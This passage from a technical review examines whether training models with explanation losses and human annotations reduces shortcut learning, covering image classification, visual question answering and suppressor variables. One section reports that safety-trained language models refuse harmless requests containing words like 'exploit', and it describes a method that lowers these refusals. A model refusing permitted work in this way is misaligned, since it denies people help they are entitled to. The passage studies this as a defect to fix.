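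relevant feature: K/(D + K), each irrelevant feature: 1/(D + K).

With K = 10, the relevant feature has a weight of 0.91 if there is one irrelevant feature, 0.50 if there are ten and 0.09 if there are a hundred. The irrelevant features share the rest. The model can use them because averaging them cancels most of the noise that was meant to make them useless.

The weakness depends on the noise being independent across features. If training shifted all D features by the same random amount, averaging them would not cancel the noise, and their combined weight would stay at 1/(1 + K), or 0.09, whatever the value of D. The formula also doesn't apply to the worst-case version, which can move all the features together. Heo and colleagues expect that version to work poorly too, because a search over many features is more likely to miss the worst change.

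They therefore also combine perturbation training with the 2017 gradient penalty, which acts on every irrelevant feature at once.

### The results of Heo and colleagues

Heo and colleagues used a harder version of Decoy MNIST because all the methods did about equally well on the original. In their version, the decoy swaps places with the digit and fills half of the image, and every pixel in it reveals the label. In the test images, the decoy matches a different digit, chosen at random.

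The table gives the percentage accuracy in the worst group, averaged over three runs. The groups are the ten digits, healthy and diseased leaves, and the three kinds of skin photograph described earlier.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Plants | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
| Average perturbation | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| Worst-case perturbation | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
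| Certified perturbation | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 |
| Worst-case perturbation and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |
| Certified perturbation and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 |

On Decoy MNIST, neither the gradient penalty nor perturbation training works well alone, but together they nearly solve the task. To find out why, Heo and colleagues looked at the gradients of two of the trained networks. With the gradient penalty, the median size of the gradient on the decoy was only 0.0023, but this was still 26% of its size on the digit. With certified perturbation, the median on the decoy was 6.7, which was 5% of its size on the digit. The penalty had shrunk all the gradients, while perturbation training had made the decoy's gradient small relative to the digit's but left a large absolute dependence on the decoy.

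These results are somewhat better than can be expected in practice. Heo and colleagues chose the settings for Decoy MNIST on validation images in which the decoy was misleading, as in the test images, and such images may not exist when all the available data contain the shortcut. With a gradient penalty of the usual strength, changing the setting κ from 3 to 0.1 lowered worst-group accuracy from 95.8% to 30.0%.

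Replacing the input gradient with another attribution did not solve the problem. A penalty on integrated gradients gave a worst-group accuracy of only 17.6%, compared with 46.2% for the ordinary gradient penalty, although integrated gradients can detect some shortcuts that the gradient misses. Adding worst-case perturbation raised accuracy to 62.1%. In a small vision transformer, a penalty on attention maps left worst-group accuracy at 8.1%, the same as ordinary training, while worst-case perturbation alone gave 37.4%.

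In the plant test, Heo and colleagues replaced the background of each picture with a constant colour. This resembles the changes that perturbation training makes, so the test favours that method over the gradient penalty. When they added strong noise to the background instead, worst-group accuracy was 22.0% for ordinary training, 34.8% for the gradient penalty and 50.8% for the gradient penalty combined with worst-case perturbation, which is about what guessing between the two classes would give.

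The differences are less certain on the skin photographs, because the gradient penalty's result varied between runs with a standard deviation of 7.4 points. Combining worst-case perturbation with the gradient penalty improved worst-group accuracy. It raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%.

Heo and colleagues also directly measured reliance on the coloured patches in the skin photographs. They painted over the patches with the image's average colour and compared accuracy on the same harmless lesions before and after.

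| Training | With the patch | Patch painted over |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case perturbation | 99.0 | 62.2 |
| Certified perturbation | 98.5 | 81.6 |
| Certified perturbation and gradient penalty | 99.6 | 82.5 |

All three networks still relied on the patch, even though training had altered its pixels thousands of times. These results are very uncertain, because the standard deviations after the patch was removed were 10 to 17 points and there are no figures for ordinary training to compare with. Still, removing a whole patch differs from the changes that the worst-case search finds, and the network trained on those changes lost 37 points.

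Heo and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained network on six classes of Salient ImageNet, whose masks mark core and spurious regions. They compared accuracy on ordinary pictures with accuracy after adding noise to the spurious regions.

| Training | Ordinary pictures | Noise in spurious regions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.4 | 87.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 88.3 | 82.2 |
| Worst-case perturbation | 93.8 | 90.2 |
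| Worst-case perturbation and gradient penalty | 94.6 | 93.8 |

The gradient penalty reduced the drop caused by noise from 8.9 to 6.1 points, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 8.1 points, so the network did worse overall. The combination reduced the drop to 0.8 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by only 1.8 points. As with the plants, the test uses the kind of change that perturbation training prepares a network for.

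On the skin photographs, training with worst-case perturbation took 4.9 times as long as ordinary training, and 7.0 times with the gradient penalty added. Certified perturbation took 2.2 times as long, about the same as the gradient penalty alone.

### Penalising the gradient around each training point

Perturbation training stops using attributions altogether. Ghitu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the study by Heo and colleagues, keep the gradient but penalise it in a whole neighbourhood of each training point:

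total loss = cross-entropy + λ × largest size of A × (gradient at x + A × ε), for ε smaller than a chosen radius.

The method is called R4, for "robustly right for the right reasons". The curved model's slope at x2 = 1 is 0, but with a radius of 0.5 the search would find a slope of −3.75 at x2 = 1.5, so the loss would no longer be 0. As with perturbation training, the network is too complex for an exact search, so one version of R4 samples random changes, another searches for the worst change, and a third computes a guaranteed upper limit.

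The method addresses curvature, meaning how quickly the slope itself changes. When a feature moves by a distance d, the output changes by approximately

slope × d + ½ × curvature × d².

An ordinary gradient penalty controls the slope only at the training point. In the curved model, the curvature at x2 = 1 is −6, so reducing x2 by 0.1 lowers the logit by about 0.03, but larger changes have a much greater effect. R4 limits the slope throughout the neighbourhood, so it also limits the effect of larger changes that stay inside the neighbourhood.

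Ghitu and colleagues criticise the combination of perturbation training and the 2017 penalty for leaving this curvature uncontrolled. The criticism matters mainly when the search fails to find the worst change, because a model whose output stays the same under every allowed change cannot have a large slope over any distance. They report that R4 makes 20% fewer errors than the best earlier methods, and that annotating 20% of the training examples is enough. Like the other methods, R4 guarantees nothing outside its radius. The threshold model is flat within 0.5 of each training point, so its loss would still be 0.

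The loss in *Where Not to Learn* also reaches beyond the training point, because its attribution runs the model on pictures with parts hidden. It scores a region by

probability of the correct class with only the region visible + 1 − that probability with the region hidden.

If the highest-scoring region is a hospital tag outside the annotated box, training lowers the model's confidence on a picture that shows only the tag and raises it on a picture without the tag. This is close to perturbation training on two specific changes, but neither picture contains another hospital's tag. In the two-input example, hiding a feature means setting it to 0, and x2 then gets the same score in the threshold model as in the model that ignores x2.

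### Using attributions to choose which inputs to alter

All these methods need annotated examples. Another approach uses attributions to find the features a model depends on, then alters those features in new training examples. In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?*, the aim is to stop image classifiers from relying on a single cue, such as the head of a swan, when the neck and wings would also identify it. Their method, called SS-CA, has four steps:

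1. Choose a competing class at random from those the model considers most likely after the correct one.
2. Divide the picture into regions and pick them one at a time, each time taking the region whose removal most favours the competing class.
3. Weaken the chosen regions by replacing them with a mixture of smoothed, blurred and average-coloured content. Keep the new picture only if the model is less sure of the correct class but still predicts it.
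4. Train on the original and the altered picture with the same label.

SS-CA uses no human annotations, so it can't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate feature. It weakens a model's reliance on the diseased part of the lung just as it would weaken reliance on a hospital tag. Like the find-another-explanation procedure of Ross and colleagues, it pushes a model towards features it has not yet used.

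The largest gain came with CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions. The table shows percentage accuracy on ordinary photographs, artistic renditions of the same objects, and sketches after training on ImageNet. Each row is a different method of choosing or filling the regions.

| Training | Photographs | Renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 31.6 | 33.9 |
| Regions from Grad-CAM | 71.6 | 31.7 | 34.2 |
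| Regions from an ordinary region search | 71.8 | 32.0 | 34.1 |
| Regions from the search with a competing class | 72.4 | 34.8 | 35.9 |
| The same search with the mixed filling | 77.1 | 49.7 | 38.0 |

On renditions, the better search accounts for 3.1 of the 18.0 points gained and the mixed filling for the other 14.9. Chen and colleagues do not report results for the same filling on randomly chosen regions, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires choosing regions by attribution.

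They also froze CLIP's image encoder and trained only a final linear layer, which can change how the classifier weighs existing features but cannot create new ones. Gains were much smaller when they trained the whole network. Accuracy on renditions rose from 37.1% to 40.8% in a vision transformer and from 36.8% to 38.4% in a convolutional network, but the convolutional network's accuracy on photographs did not improve.

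### Refusals triggered by single words

Safety training can cause a similar problem in language models. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may start refusing any request that contains a word such as "exploit", including harmless ones about protecting a computer. *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses attributions to reduce refusals of harmless requests in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

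They mask each token of a harmful request in turn and measure how much the probability of the refusal changes:

score of a token = size of the average over the refusal's tokens of [log p with the token masked − log p with the full request].

This is occlusion applied to a whole answer. Up to 15 of the highest-scoring tokens, but no more than half of the request, are given to GPT-4o, which writes a harmless request that contains them. Another model writes a helpful answer. Training then mixes these examples with the harmful requests, so the words no longer predict whether to refuse.

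Liu and colleagues tested the choice of tokens by changing only how they selected them. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers.

| Tokens used for the harmless requests | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests resisted |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 48.7% | 90.2% |
| Random | 35.3% | 80.2% |
| Input times gradient | 34.3% | 80.1% |
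| Attention rollout | 32.7% | 85.3% |
| Masking | 28.0% | 85.9% |

Choosing tokens at random reduced refusals by 13.4 points, compared with 20.7 for masking. A random choice often includes some of the sensitive words because it can cover up to half of the request. The refusal figures come from 300 harmless requests, so the differences between random tokens, gradients and attention could easily be due to chance. Masking looks better than these three on both measures, but the model still resisted fewer harmful requests than it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

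The full method also reduces the model's dependence on the chat template, the fixed text and markers around a request. This part doesn't need attribution because the shortcut's location is already known. Training blocks the model's attention to the template and requires the same safe answer as before. With this step alone, the average loss of resistance when the template was removed fell from 12.8 to 4.8 points. With training on the contrasting requests alone, the loss was 14.4 points, so training on one kind of altered input did not protect the model against another.

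Liu and colleagues then tested whether the model relied on sensitive words, using 150 harmful requests and 150 harmless ones containing the same words. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model resisted 98.7% of the harmful requests but also refused 94.7% of the harmless ones. With the full method, the figures were 98.0% and 32.7%. The same procedure produced the harmless test requests and the training examples, so the improvement may be smaller on requests written by people. On three separate sets of harmless requests, the full method lowered the average refusal rate after reinforcement learning from 74.3% to 31.0%.

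## Whether the gains come from the annotations

Higher accuracy after training with an explanation loss could come from the information in the annotations, or from the way any extra penalty disturbs training. Work on visual question answering has separated the two causes most directly.

### Language priors and the VQA-CP test

In visual question answering (VQA), a model answers a question about a picture by choosing from a list of a thousand or more answers. Many answers are easy to guess without the picture. For example, Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*, note that "tennis" is the answer to about 40% of the questions that begin with "what sport". Such a link between a question's wording and its answer is called a language prior, and a model that depends on it is using a shortcut.

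Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) measured how much models depend on language priors in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*. On the standard VQA v2 dataset, a model given only the question was right 43.0% of the time, compared with 59.7% for the best full model they tested.

They then redivided the same pictures and questions to make VQA-CP ("changing priors"). They grouped questions that share both their first few words and their answer, and put each group in either the training set or the test set. In one version, the most common answer to "what sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set. On the VQA v2 questions divided this way, the question-only model fell to 16.0% and the best full model to 36.3%.

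### How HINT and SCR fine-tune a model

Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR (self-critical reasoning), use explanation losses to make a VQA model depend more on the picture. Both start from a trained model called UpDn, in which an object detector finds up to 36 regions in the picture and describes each with a list of numbers. The model then weighs the regions by attention and predicts an answer.

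Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, took their annotations from an earlier experiment in which people sharpened parts of a blurred picture until they could answer the question. These maps cover about 6% of the data. HINT turns a map into one score per region:

human importance = E_in / (E_in + E_out),

where E_in is the map's average value inside the region and E_out its average value outside. A region with averages of 0.6 inside and 0.2 outside scores 0.75. The model's own score α for a region is the gradient of the correct answer's score, added up over the numbers that describe the region.

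Human scores lie between 0 and 1 and gradients have no fixed range, so HINT compares only the two rankings:

HINT loss = Σ abs(αᵢ − αⱼ) over the pairs of regions that the model ranks in the wrong order.

Fine-tuning on this loss together with the task loss raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 39.5% to 46.7%. Fitting UpDn's attention weights to the same maps left it at 39.4%. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute the difference to gradients reflecting each region's influence on the answer more faithfully than attention weights do. When they hid regions one at a time, the effect on the answer had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the gradients but only 0.10 with the attention weights.

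SCR does not need a full ranking. It uses a set of six candidate regions and assumes that at least one of them matters. Its first loss is

influence loss = the smallest value, over regions v in the set, of Σ max(0, S(w) − S(v)),

where w runs over the regions outside the set and S is the correct answer's sensitivity to a region, calculated like α. The loss is 0 once one candidate matters at least as much as every region outside the set.

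SCR's second loss takes up to five wrong answers that the model prefers to the correct one and makes those answers less sensitive to that candidate. For instance, bathrooms are rare in the training data, so models tend to call them bedrooms. This loss reduces the support that a visible sink gives to "bedroom".

SCR raised accuracy from 39.7% to 49.5% when the candidate regions came from human-written explanations. Accuracy still reached 48.5% when a program chose the regions by matching nouns in the question and answer, although these regions included only 57% of the objects found using the written explanations. Most of the gain therefore did not need human explanations. The gain was also concentrated in yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 42.7% to 72.4%. On questions about numbers, accuracy fell from 11.9% to 10.9%.

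### The same gain from random annotations

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated both methods with deliberately wrong annotations. Inverted cues replace each human score with 1 minus that score, so the most important region becomes the least important. Random cues are random numbers between 0 and 1, fixed in one version and changed with every pass through the data in another. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs. The last row shows a penalty that uses no cues.

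| Fine-tuning | VQA-CP training | VQA-CP test | Test, yes/no questions only | VQA v2 validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (UpDn) | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human cues | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted cues | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random cues | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 59.5 |
| HINT, changing random cues | 71.9 | 48.1 | 67.1 | 59.4 |
| SCR, human cues | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 61.3 |
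| SCR, inverted cues | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 59.1 |
| SCR, fixed random cues | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 61.4 |
| Penalty without cues | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 62.6 |

Models with the wrong cues scored within 0.2 points of those with human cues, and statistical tests found no significant difference. The HINT model with human cues and the one with random cues were both right or both wrong on about 91% of questions, while each agreed with the original UpDn in this way on only 82–84%.

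The formula for the HINT loss helps to explain this. If the cues change at random, every pair of regions has an even chance of being in the wrong order, whatever the model does. The average loss is then half the sum of abs(αᵢ − αⱼ) over all pairs. This penalizes differences in sensitivity between regions but contains no information about which region matters.

Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuning works by making the model forget its language priors. In the VQA-CP training set "no" is more common than "yes", and in the test set "yes" is more common. If 80% of the training answers were "no" and 80% of the test answers were "yes", a model that always said "no" would score 20% on the test, and one that guessed at random would score 50%. Anything that weakens the preference for "no" will therefore raise the score. The original UpDn scored only 41.1% on yes/no questions, worse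 than random guessing. HINT with human cues raised this by 24 points, but gained only 0.3 points on questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers.

Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2020), including Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, found in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* that VQA-CP rewards such methods in general. Answers that are common in the training set tend to be rare in the test set, and vice versa. VQA-CP also has no official validation set, so most researchers chose their settings on the test set itself. A rule that drew answers at random beat the best published methods on some types of question.

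To test their explanation, Shrestha and colleagues designed the penalty without cues:

total loss = BCE(p, correct answers) + λ × BCE(p, 0),

where BCE is binary cross-entropy and p is the list of probabilities for all the answers. The second term pushes every probability towards 0, including that of the correct answer. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training examples raised test accuracy to 48.9%. A network flexible enough to minimise this loss exactly would divide every probability by 1 + λ, which would not change the ranking of the answers. The gain therefore probably comes from the way a short period of fine-tuning disturbs what the model has learned.

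### How far the random-cue result reaches

HINT and SCR improve accuracy on VQA-CP by eight or nine points, but the same gains appear without information about which regions are right, so they are not evidence that either method taught the model to use those regions. Friedrich and colleagues later saw a similar pattern outside VQA, when CDEP improved accuracy on Decoy MNIST almost as much with arbitrary masks as with correct ones.

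Human cues did move the attributions in the intended direction. With HINT and human cues, the rank correlation between the model's sensitivities and the human scores rose from 0.01 to 0.10, compared with 0.05–0.06 with random cues. Shrestha and colleagues also counted how often a correct answer was most sensitive to one of the three most relevant regions. The share was 29.8% for HINT and 19.8% for SCR, higher than with wrong cues. If each picture has 36 regions, choosing one at random would give about 8%. Still, at least 70% of the correct answers were most sensitive to some other region.

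The fall in training accuracy is weaker evidence than the random cues. Shrestha and colleagues expect accuracy to improve on both the training and test data if a model truly uses the picture. But language priors help on the training data, so a model that stopped using them could lose accuracy there even if it had learned to use the right part of the picture.

The result also does not rule out a benefit from annotations in other methods or on other tests. The experiments covered only two losses, one model and two splits of the same set of questions, and any weakening of the priors raises scores on the VQA-CP test.

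### Four objectives in VisFIS

The reply came from Ying and colleagues, who set out in 2022 to find a method that would fail with random annotations. In VisFIS, x_e is the picture with only the important regions visible, x_u is the picture with only the unimportant ones, and f gives the probability of each answer. Four terms are added to the task loss, each with its own weight:

- sufficiency = cross-entropy of f(x_e) with the correct answer
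- uncertainty = KL(uniform distribution, f(x_u))
- invariance = Σ abs(aᵢ) over the unimportant regions
- alignment = 1 − cosine similarity of a and e.

Here a is the model's attribution map, calculated from input gradients, and e is the human-annotated map. For a question about the colour of a cube, the sufficiency term trains the model to answer correctly when only the cube is visible. The uncertainty term trains it to assign equal probability to all answers when the cube is hidden. Only the invariance and alignment terms are explanation losses. The sufficiency and uncertainty terms use the annotations to alter the input, as perturbation training does.

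The tests used three collections. CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated pictures with exact masks, GQA has photographs with generated questions, and VQA-HAT has photographs with the sharpening maps that HINT used. Ying and colleagues grouped questions by their first few words, then put 80% of each group in either the familiar or the out-of-distribution data and the remaining 20% in the other. They chose settings on familiar data only, which avoids tuning on the test set. The table gives UpDn's accuracy in per cent. "Random hiding" means training on pictures with randomly chosen regions hidden, without using annotations.

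| Training | CLEVR-XAI, familiar | CLEVR-XAI, out of distribution | GQA, out of distribution | VQA-HAT, out of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random hiding | 71.7 | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 71.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 71.5 | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 69.7 | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

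With random annotations, VisFIS did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets, so its gains depend on the content of the annotations. HINT and SCR did no better than random hiding on CLEVR-XAI, despite their large gains on VQA-CP. VisFIS helped less with a stronger model, LXMERT, raising its out-of-distribution accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 73.8% to 74.8%.

VisFIS combines several uses of the annotations, so its total gain does not show what the explanation losses contribute. Ying and colleagues ran two experiments that help separate the effects of these uses. They first added one objective at a time to ordinary training, and then trained the full method but gave one objective random annotations. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy on CLEVR-XAI, where ordinary training reaches 36.8% and the full method 43.8%.

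| Objective | Only this objective added | Full method, random annotations for this objective |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 41.6 | 39.6 |
| Sufficiency | 40.9 | 36.7 |
| Uncertainty | 38.3 | 41.9 |
| Invariance | 38.9 | 44.2 |

The alignment loss alone added 4.8 points, the most of any objective, and giving it random annotations lowered the full method's performance by 4.2 points. This is the best evidence in the study that an explanation loss can use the information in annotations. The invariance loss, which is the most similar to the 2017 loss of Ross and colleagues, did just as well with random annotations, so its contribution may be a general effect of penalising attributions.

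Sufficiency accounts for most of the collapse with random annotations. When the mask is wrong, it hides the relevant object but still trains the model to give the right answer, so the model learns to guess. The 10.5-point gap between real and random annotations in the full method therefore overstates what the real annotations add, because part of the gap is harm from bad training examples.

Comparing the full method with a version that uses the annotations only to alter inputs gives a fairer estimate of what the explanation losses add. That version, which combines sufficiency and uncertainty, reached 41.5%. Adding the two explanation losses, alignment and invariance, raised this to 43.8%, so they contributed about 2.2 of the 7.0 points gained over ordinary training.

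### Plausibility, faithfulness and accuracy

If VisFIS worked by making the model's attributions resemble human ones, models with more plausible attributions should be more accurate. Across the CLEVR-XAI models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was 0.14 ± 0.19. The full method had a lower plausibility score than ordinary training (0.23 against 0.29) but higher accuracy. Ying and colleagues measured plausibility here with an attribution method that shows the model one region at a time, not with the gradients that VisFIS fits.

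Sorting four million individual predictions by how faithful their maps were showed a clearer pattern. Among the most faithful maps, the model was right about 90% of the time when the map agreed fully with the human one, and about 12.5% of the time when it agreed least. Among unfaithful maps, agreement had almost no relation to accuracy. This fits the idea that using the right region tends to give the right answer, but the correlation does not prove that making a map more plausible makes the prediction correct.

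Ying and colleagues also tested three scores that are meant to show whether a model is right for the right reasons:

- accuracy when only the important regions are visible
- the share of predictions that stay the same when unimportant regions are added
- confidence when only unimportant regions are visible, which should be low.

VisFIS improved all three scores. The first rose from 48.8% to 76.7%, the second rose from 77.9% to 91.7%, and the third, confidence, fell from 55.2% to 43.6%. But random hiding, which uses no annotations, reached 73.6% on the first and 92.6% on the second. Models seem to do well on such scores largely because they were trained on partly hidden pictures.

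The three scores also predicted models' accuracy on out-of-distribution data poorly, with correlations of 0.33, 0.16 and 0.02. Accuracy on familiar data had a correlation of 0.86, and a formula that combined it with the three scores did no better, at 0.85.

In these tests, however, only the frequencies of the answers changed, and models that did well on familiar data generally did well on the new data too. Ordinary accuracy would be a much poorer guide to performance on new data if models could rely on a shortcut like the hospital tag. The result is a reason to doubt that the three scores can replace an out-of-distribution test.

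### When the relevant object is missing from the input

The object detector limits all these experiments. If it misses the cow in a picture, no loss can teach the model to use the cow. Reich and Schultz (2024) found in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* that the detector had supplied all the relevant objects for only 30% of their GQA training questions and about 26% of the test questions.

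The annotations were also less accurate than they seemed. Researchers usually count a region as relevant if it overlaps the annotated object, even if the detector described it as something else. By this rule, the average question had 5.4 relevant regions, but only 2.6 of them had the right content.

Reich and Schultz corrected both faults. They described each region by its name, attributes and position so they could check its content. In the training data, they corrected wrong descriptions and added missing objects. They then counted a region as relevant only if its position and content both matched. They left the test data uncorrected but reported separate results for the questions whose relevant objects the detector had found. The table gives UpDn's out-of-distribution accuracy (%) on those questions.

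| Method | Detector's descriptions | Corrected, matched by position | Corrected, matched by position and content |
|---|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 55.9 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| Attention alignment | 55.3 | 64.0 | 66.2 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 63.4 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 66.4 | 68.8 |

Correcting the training pictures raised accuracy by 6.6 points without any explanation loss. With the corrected pictures, every method also beat training without annotations, HINT by 1.7 points and VisFIS by 6.3. HINT and attention alignment had lowered accuracy when they used the detector's own descriptions, so the earlier failures may have come partly from faulty data.

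The last two columns use the same pictures but different annotations, so the difference between them is some evidence that better annotations help. The difference is 2.4 points for VisFIS and less than one point for HINT and SCR. However, matching by content also replaces graded scores with all-or-nothing ones, and Reich and Schultz do not report a version with random annotations.

The benefit also depended on the model and the data. In LXMERT with corrected pictures, VisFIS raised accuracy from 69.9% to 72.7%, but HINT lowered it to 67.7%. On VQA-HAT, the corrected set-up brought no consistent gain. With VisFIS, the model relied on the relevant objects for 18.7% of questions, up from 8.4%, but accuracy stayed at 28.6%. This test is less conclusive than the one on GQA because VQA-HAT's annotations are much sparser and its questions depend less on particular objects.

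A second study helps explain why a model's accuracy can diverge from its reliance on the relevant objects. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) examined four out-of-distribution tests and found that models could answer many of the questions without relying on those objects, since changing the answer frequencies removes one shortcut but leaves others. On one version of GQA, UpDn answered 44.6% of the questions correctly, and two thirds of those correct answers did not depend properly on the relevant objects.

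Their alternative keeps the question but changes the object. For example, if the answer was "cat", they alter the description of the relevant region so that the correct answer becomes "dog". UpDn scored 16.3% on such questions after ordinary training and 64.4% after training on corrected pictures, again without an explanation loss. Only about 3% of the questions had correct answers that did not rely on the relevant objects. Higher accuracy on such a test is much better evidence that a model relies on the picture than higher accuracy on VQA-CP is.

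### A random-label control of the same strength

Any study that credits a gain to annotations needs to train three versions of the model: one without annotations, one with random annotations and one with real ones. The total gain then has two parts:

total gain = (random − none) + (real − random).

The first part is the general effect of the penalty, and the second is the effect of the information in the annotations. The table shows this split for the test accuracies above, with fixed random annotations.

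| Method and test | Total gain | Random − none | Real − random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HINT, VQA-CP | 8.1 | 8.0 | 0.1 |
| SCR, VQA-CP | 9.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| VisFIS, CLEVR-XAI | 7.0 | −3.5 | 10.5 |

When the middle figure is negative, as for VisFIS, the random annotations did harm, and the last figure overstates the benefit of the real ones. The real annotations must then also beat ordinary training. The middle and last figures can also both be positive. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) reports this for language models that learned to write an explanation with each answer. Training with random words in place of the explanations beat training without explanations in most cases, and training with the real explanations beat training with random words.

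The random annotations should resemble the real ones in everything except their link to the example. Shuffling the scores among the regions of each picture preserves how many regions are marked and how strongly. Using another picture's annotation is a stricter control because it also preserves annotators' habits, such as marking the centre.

The effect of random annotations also depends on whether they stay the same throughout training. A sufficiency loss that hid a new random set of regions each time improved accuracy on CLEVR-XAI by 2.3 points when used alone, whereas hiding the same random set every time ruined VisFIS.

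Using the same λ for real and random annotations does not guarantee the same penalty strength. Suppose a model's sensitivities to three regions are 4, 1 and 0, and humans rank the regions in the same order. The HINT loss is 0 with the real annotations. A random ranking reverses each pair of regions half the time, so the loss averages (3 + 4 + 1)/2 = 4, and it keeps changing the model after the real one has stopped. A study should therefore try several values of λ for both versions and compare runs in which the explanation loss has changed the model about equally, for instance runs with the same fall in training accuracy.

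Shrestha and colleagues' results for SCR pass this check. Human cues lowered training accuracy to 75.9% and random cues lowered it to 70.0%, so those two runs differ in strength. But inverted cues lowered it to 75.7%, about as much as human cues did, and test accuracy was still the same.

Matching the strength can change the conclusion in other areas too. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) tested whether a direction inside a language model carries information about a particular cue. Removing that direction had a much larger effect than removing a random one. But removing a direction fitted to shuffled labels, with edits of about the same size, reproduced 61–76% of the effect.

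## Whether attributions in the right region mean less reliance on shortcuts

Even when real annotations work better than random ones, they can leave out part of what a good model needs. Most annotations only mark a region, but the argument for explanation losses assumes that they capture the right reasons. A mask around a diseased lung excludes anything elsewhere in the image that helps to interpret the lung, and it still includes any shortcut that affects the lung's own pixels.

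### A feature that is useful only in combination

Suppose that a model has to predict a signal s from two measurements,

x1 = s + n, x2 = n,

where s and n are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The measurement x2 is pure noise and contains no information about s, so an expert would mark it as irrelevant. Yet x1 − x2 equals s exactly, so a model that uses both measurements has a mean squared error of 0. Without x2, the best possible prediction is x1/2, and its error is 0.5.

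An explanation loss moves the model from the better solution towards the worse one. For a linear model with weights w1 and w2, adding λ × w2² to the squared error gives

w1 = (1 + λ)/(1 + 2λ), w2 = −1/(1 + 2λ), error = 2λ²/(1 + 2λ)².

As λ increases, the model agrees better with the annotation but predicts worse. The error is 0.01 for λ = 0.1, 0.22 for λ = 1 and 0.45 for λ = 10.

Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this example in which s is 1 or −1. It contrasts suppressors, which have no association with the label, with confounders, such as a watermark that appears mostly on one class. A confounder is associated with the label and can mislead the model when that association breaks.

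Attribution maps do not show this difference. Wilming and colleagues derived the scores that common techniques give when the noise in the two features is correlated. Gradients gave the suppressor a non-zero score, as did tests that remove or scramble a feature. These scores describe the model correctly, because changing x2 alone does change the output. The mistake is in the annotation, which marks a feature without information about the label as one that a good model should ignore.

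The covariance between each feature and the model's output does give x2 a score of 0, and x1 a score of 1. But this technique would not work in an explanation loss against shortcuts, because a shortcut that always equals the intended feature has the same covariance with the output whether or not the model uses it.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, give examples of suppressors in real data. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age, yet a model may need a patient's age to interpret the reading because normal blood pressure depends on age. Lighting and weather can be suppressors in photographs. Haufe and colleagues conclude that experts cannot reject a model simply because its attribution map differs from their expectations. Even a high score for gender or race may mean that the model is removing that attribute's effect from other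 measurements.

Chest X-rays are a similar case. According to *Diagnosing Lung Abnormalities Related to Heart Failure*, doctors may suspect an enlarged heart when it is more than half as wide as the chest. A heart 14 cm wide is 47% of the width of a 30 cm chest, but 54% of the width of a 26 cm chest. A mask drawn around the heart alone excludes the edges of the chest, which a model needs to compare the two widths.

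*Radiological Cardiothoracic Ratio in Evidence-Based Medicine* explains that the heart, which lies near the front of the chest, looks wider when the X-ray beam enters from the front. A label on the film that gives the beam's direction could help a model correct for this. But hospitals often use this view at the bedside for patients too ill for the usual one, so the label can also be a shortcut for severe illness. A mask can only include or exclude the label, so it can't allow the correction while preventing the shortcut.

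### Overlap with expert masks on shifted X-rays

If marking the right region captures the right reasons, models whose attributions move into that region should also do better when a shortcut fails. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, which they revised in 2021, expected to find this and did not. They compared ordinary training with five ways of using a mask:

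- The 2017 loss of Ross and colleagues penalises input gradients outside the mask.
- GradMask also penalises gradients outside the mask, but uses the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores.
- ActDiff compares the network's internal activity on the full image and on a masked copy, in which the pixels outside the mask are shuffled.
- The adversarial method trains a second network to tell from this activity whether an image was masked, and trains the classifier to make that impossible.
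- Masked training uses only the masked copies, although the test images are complete.

Only the 2017 loss and GradMask are explanation losses. ActDiff uses no attribution map. Its loss is

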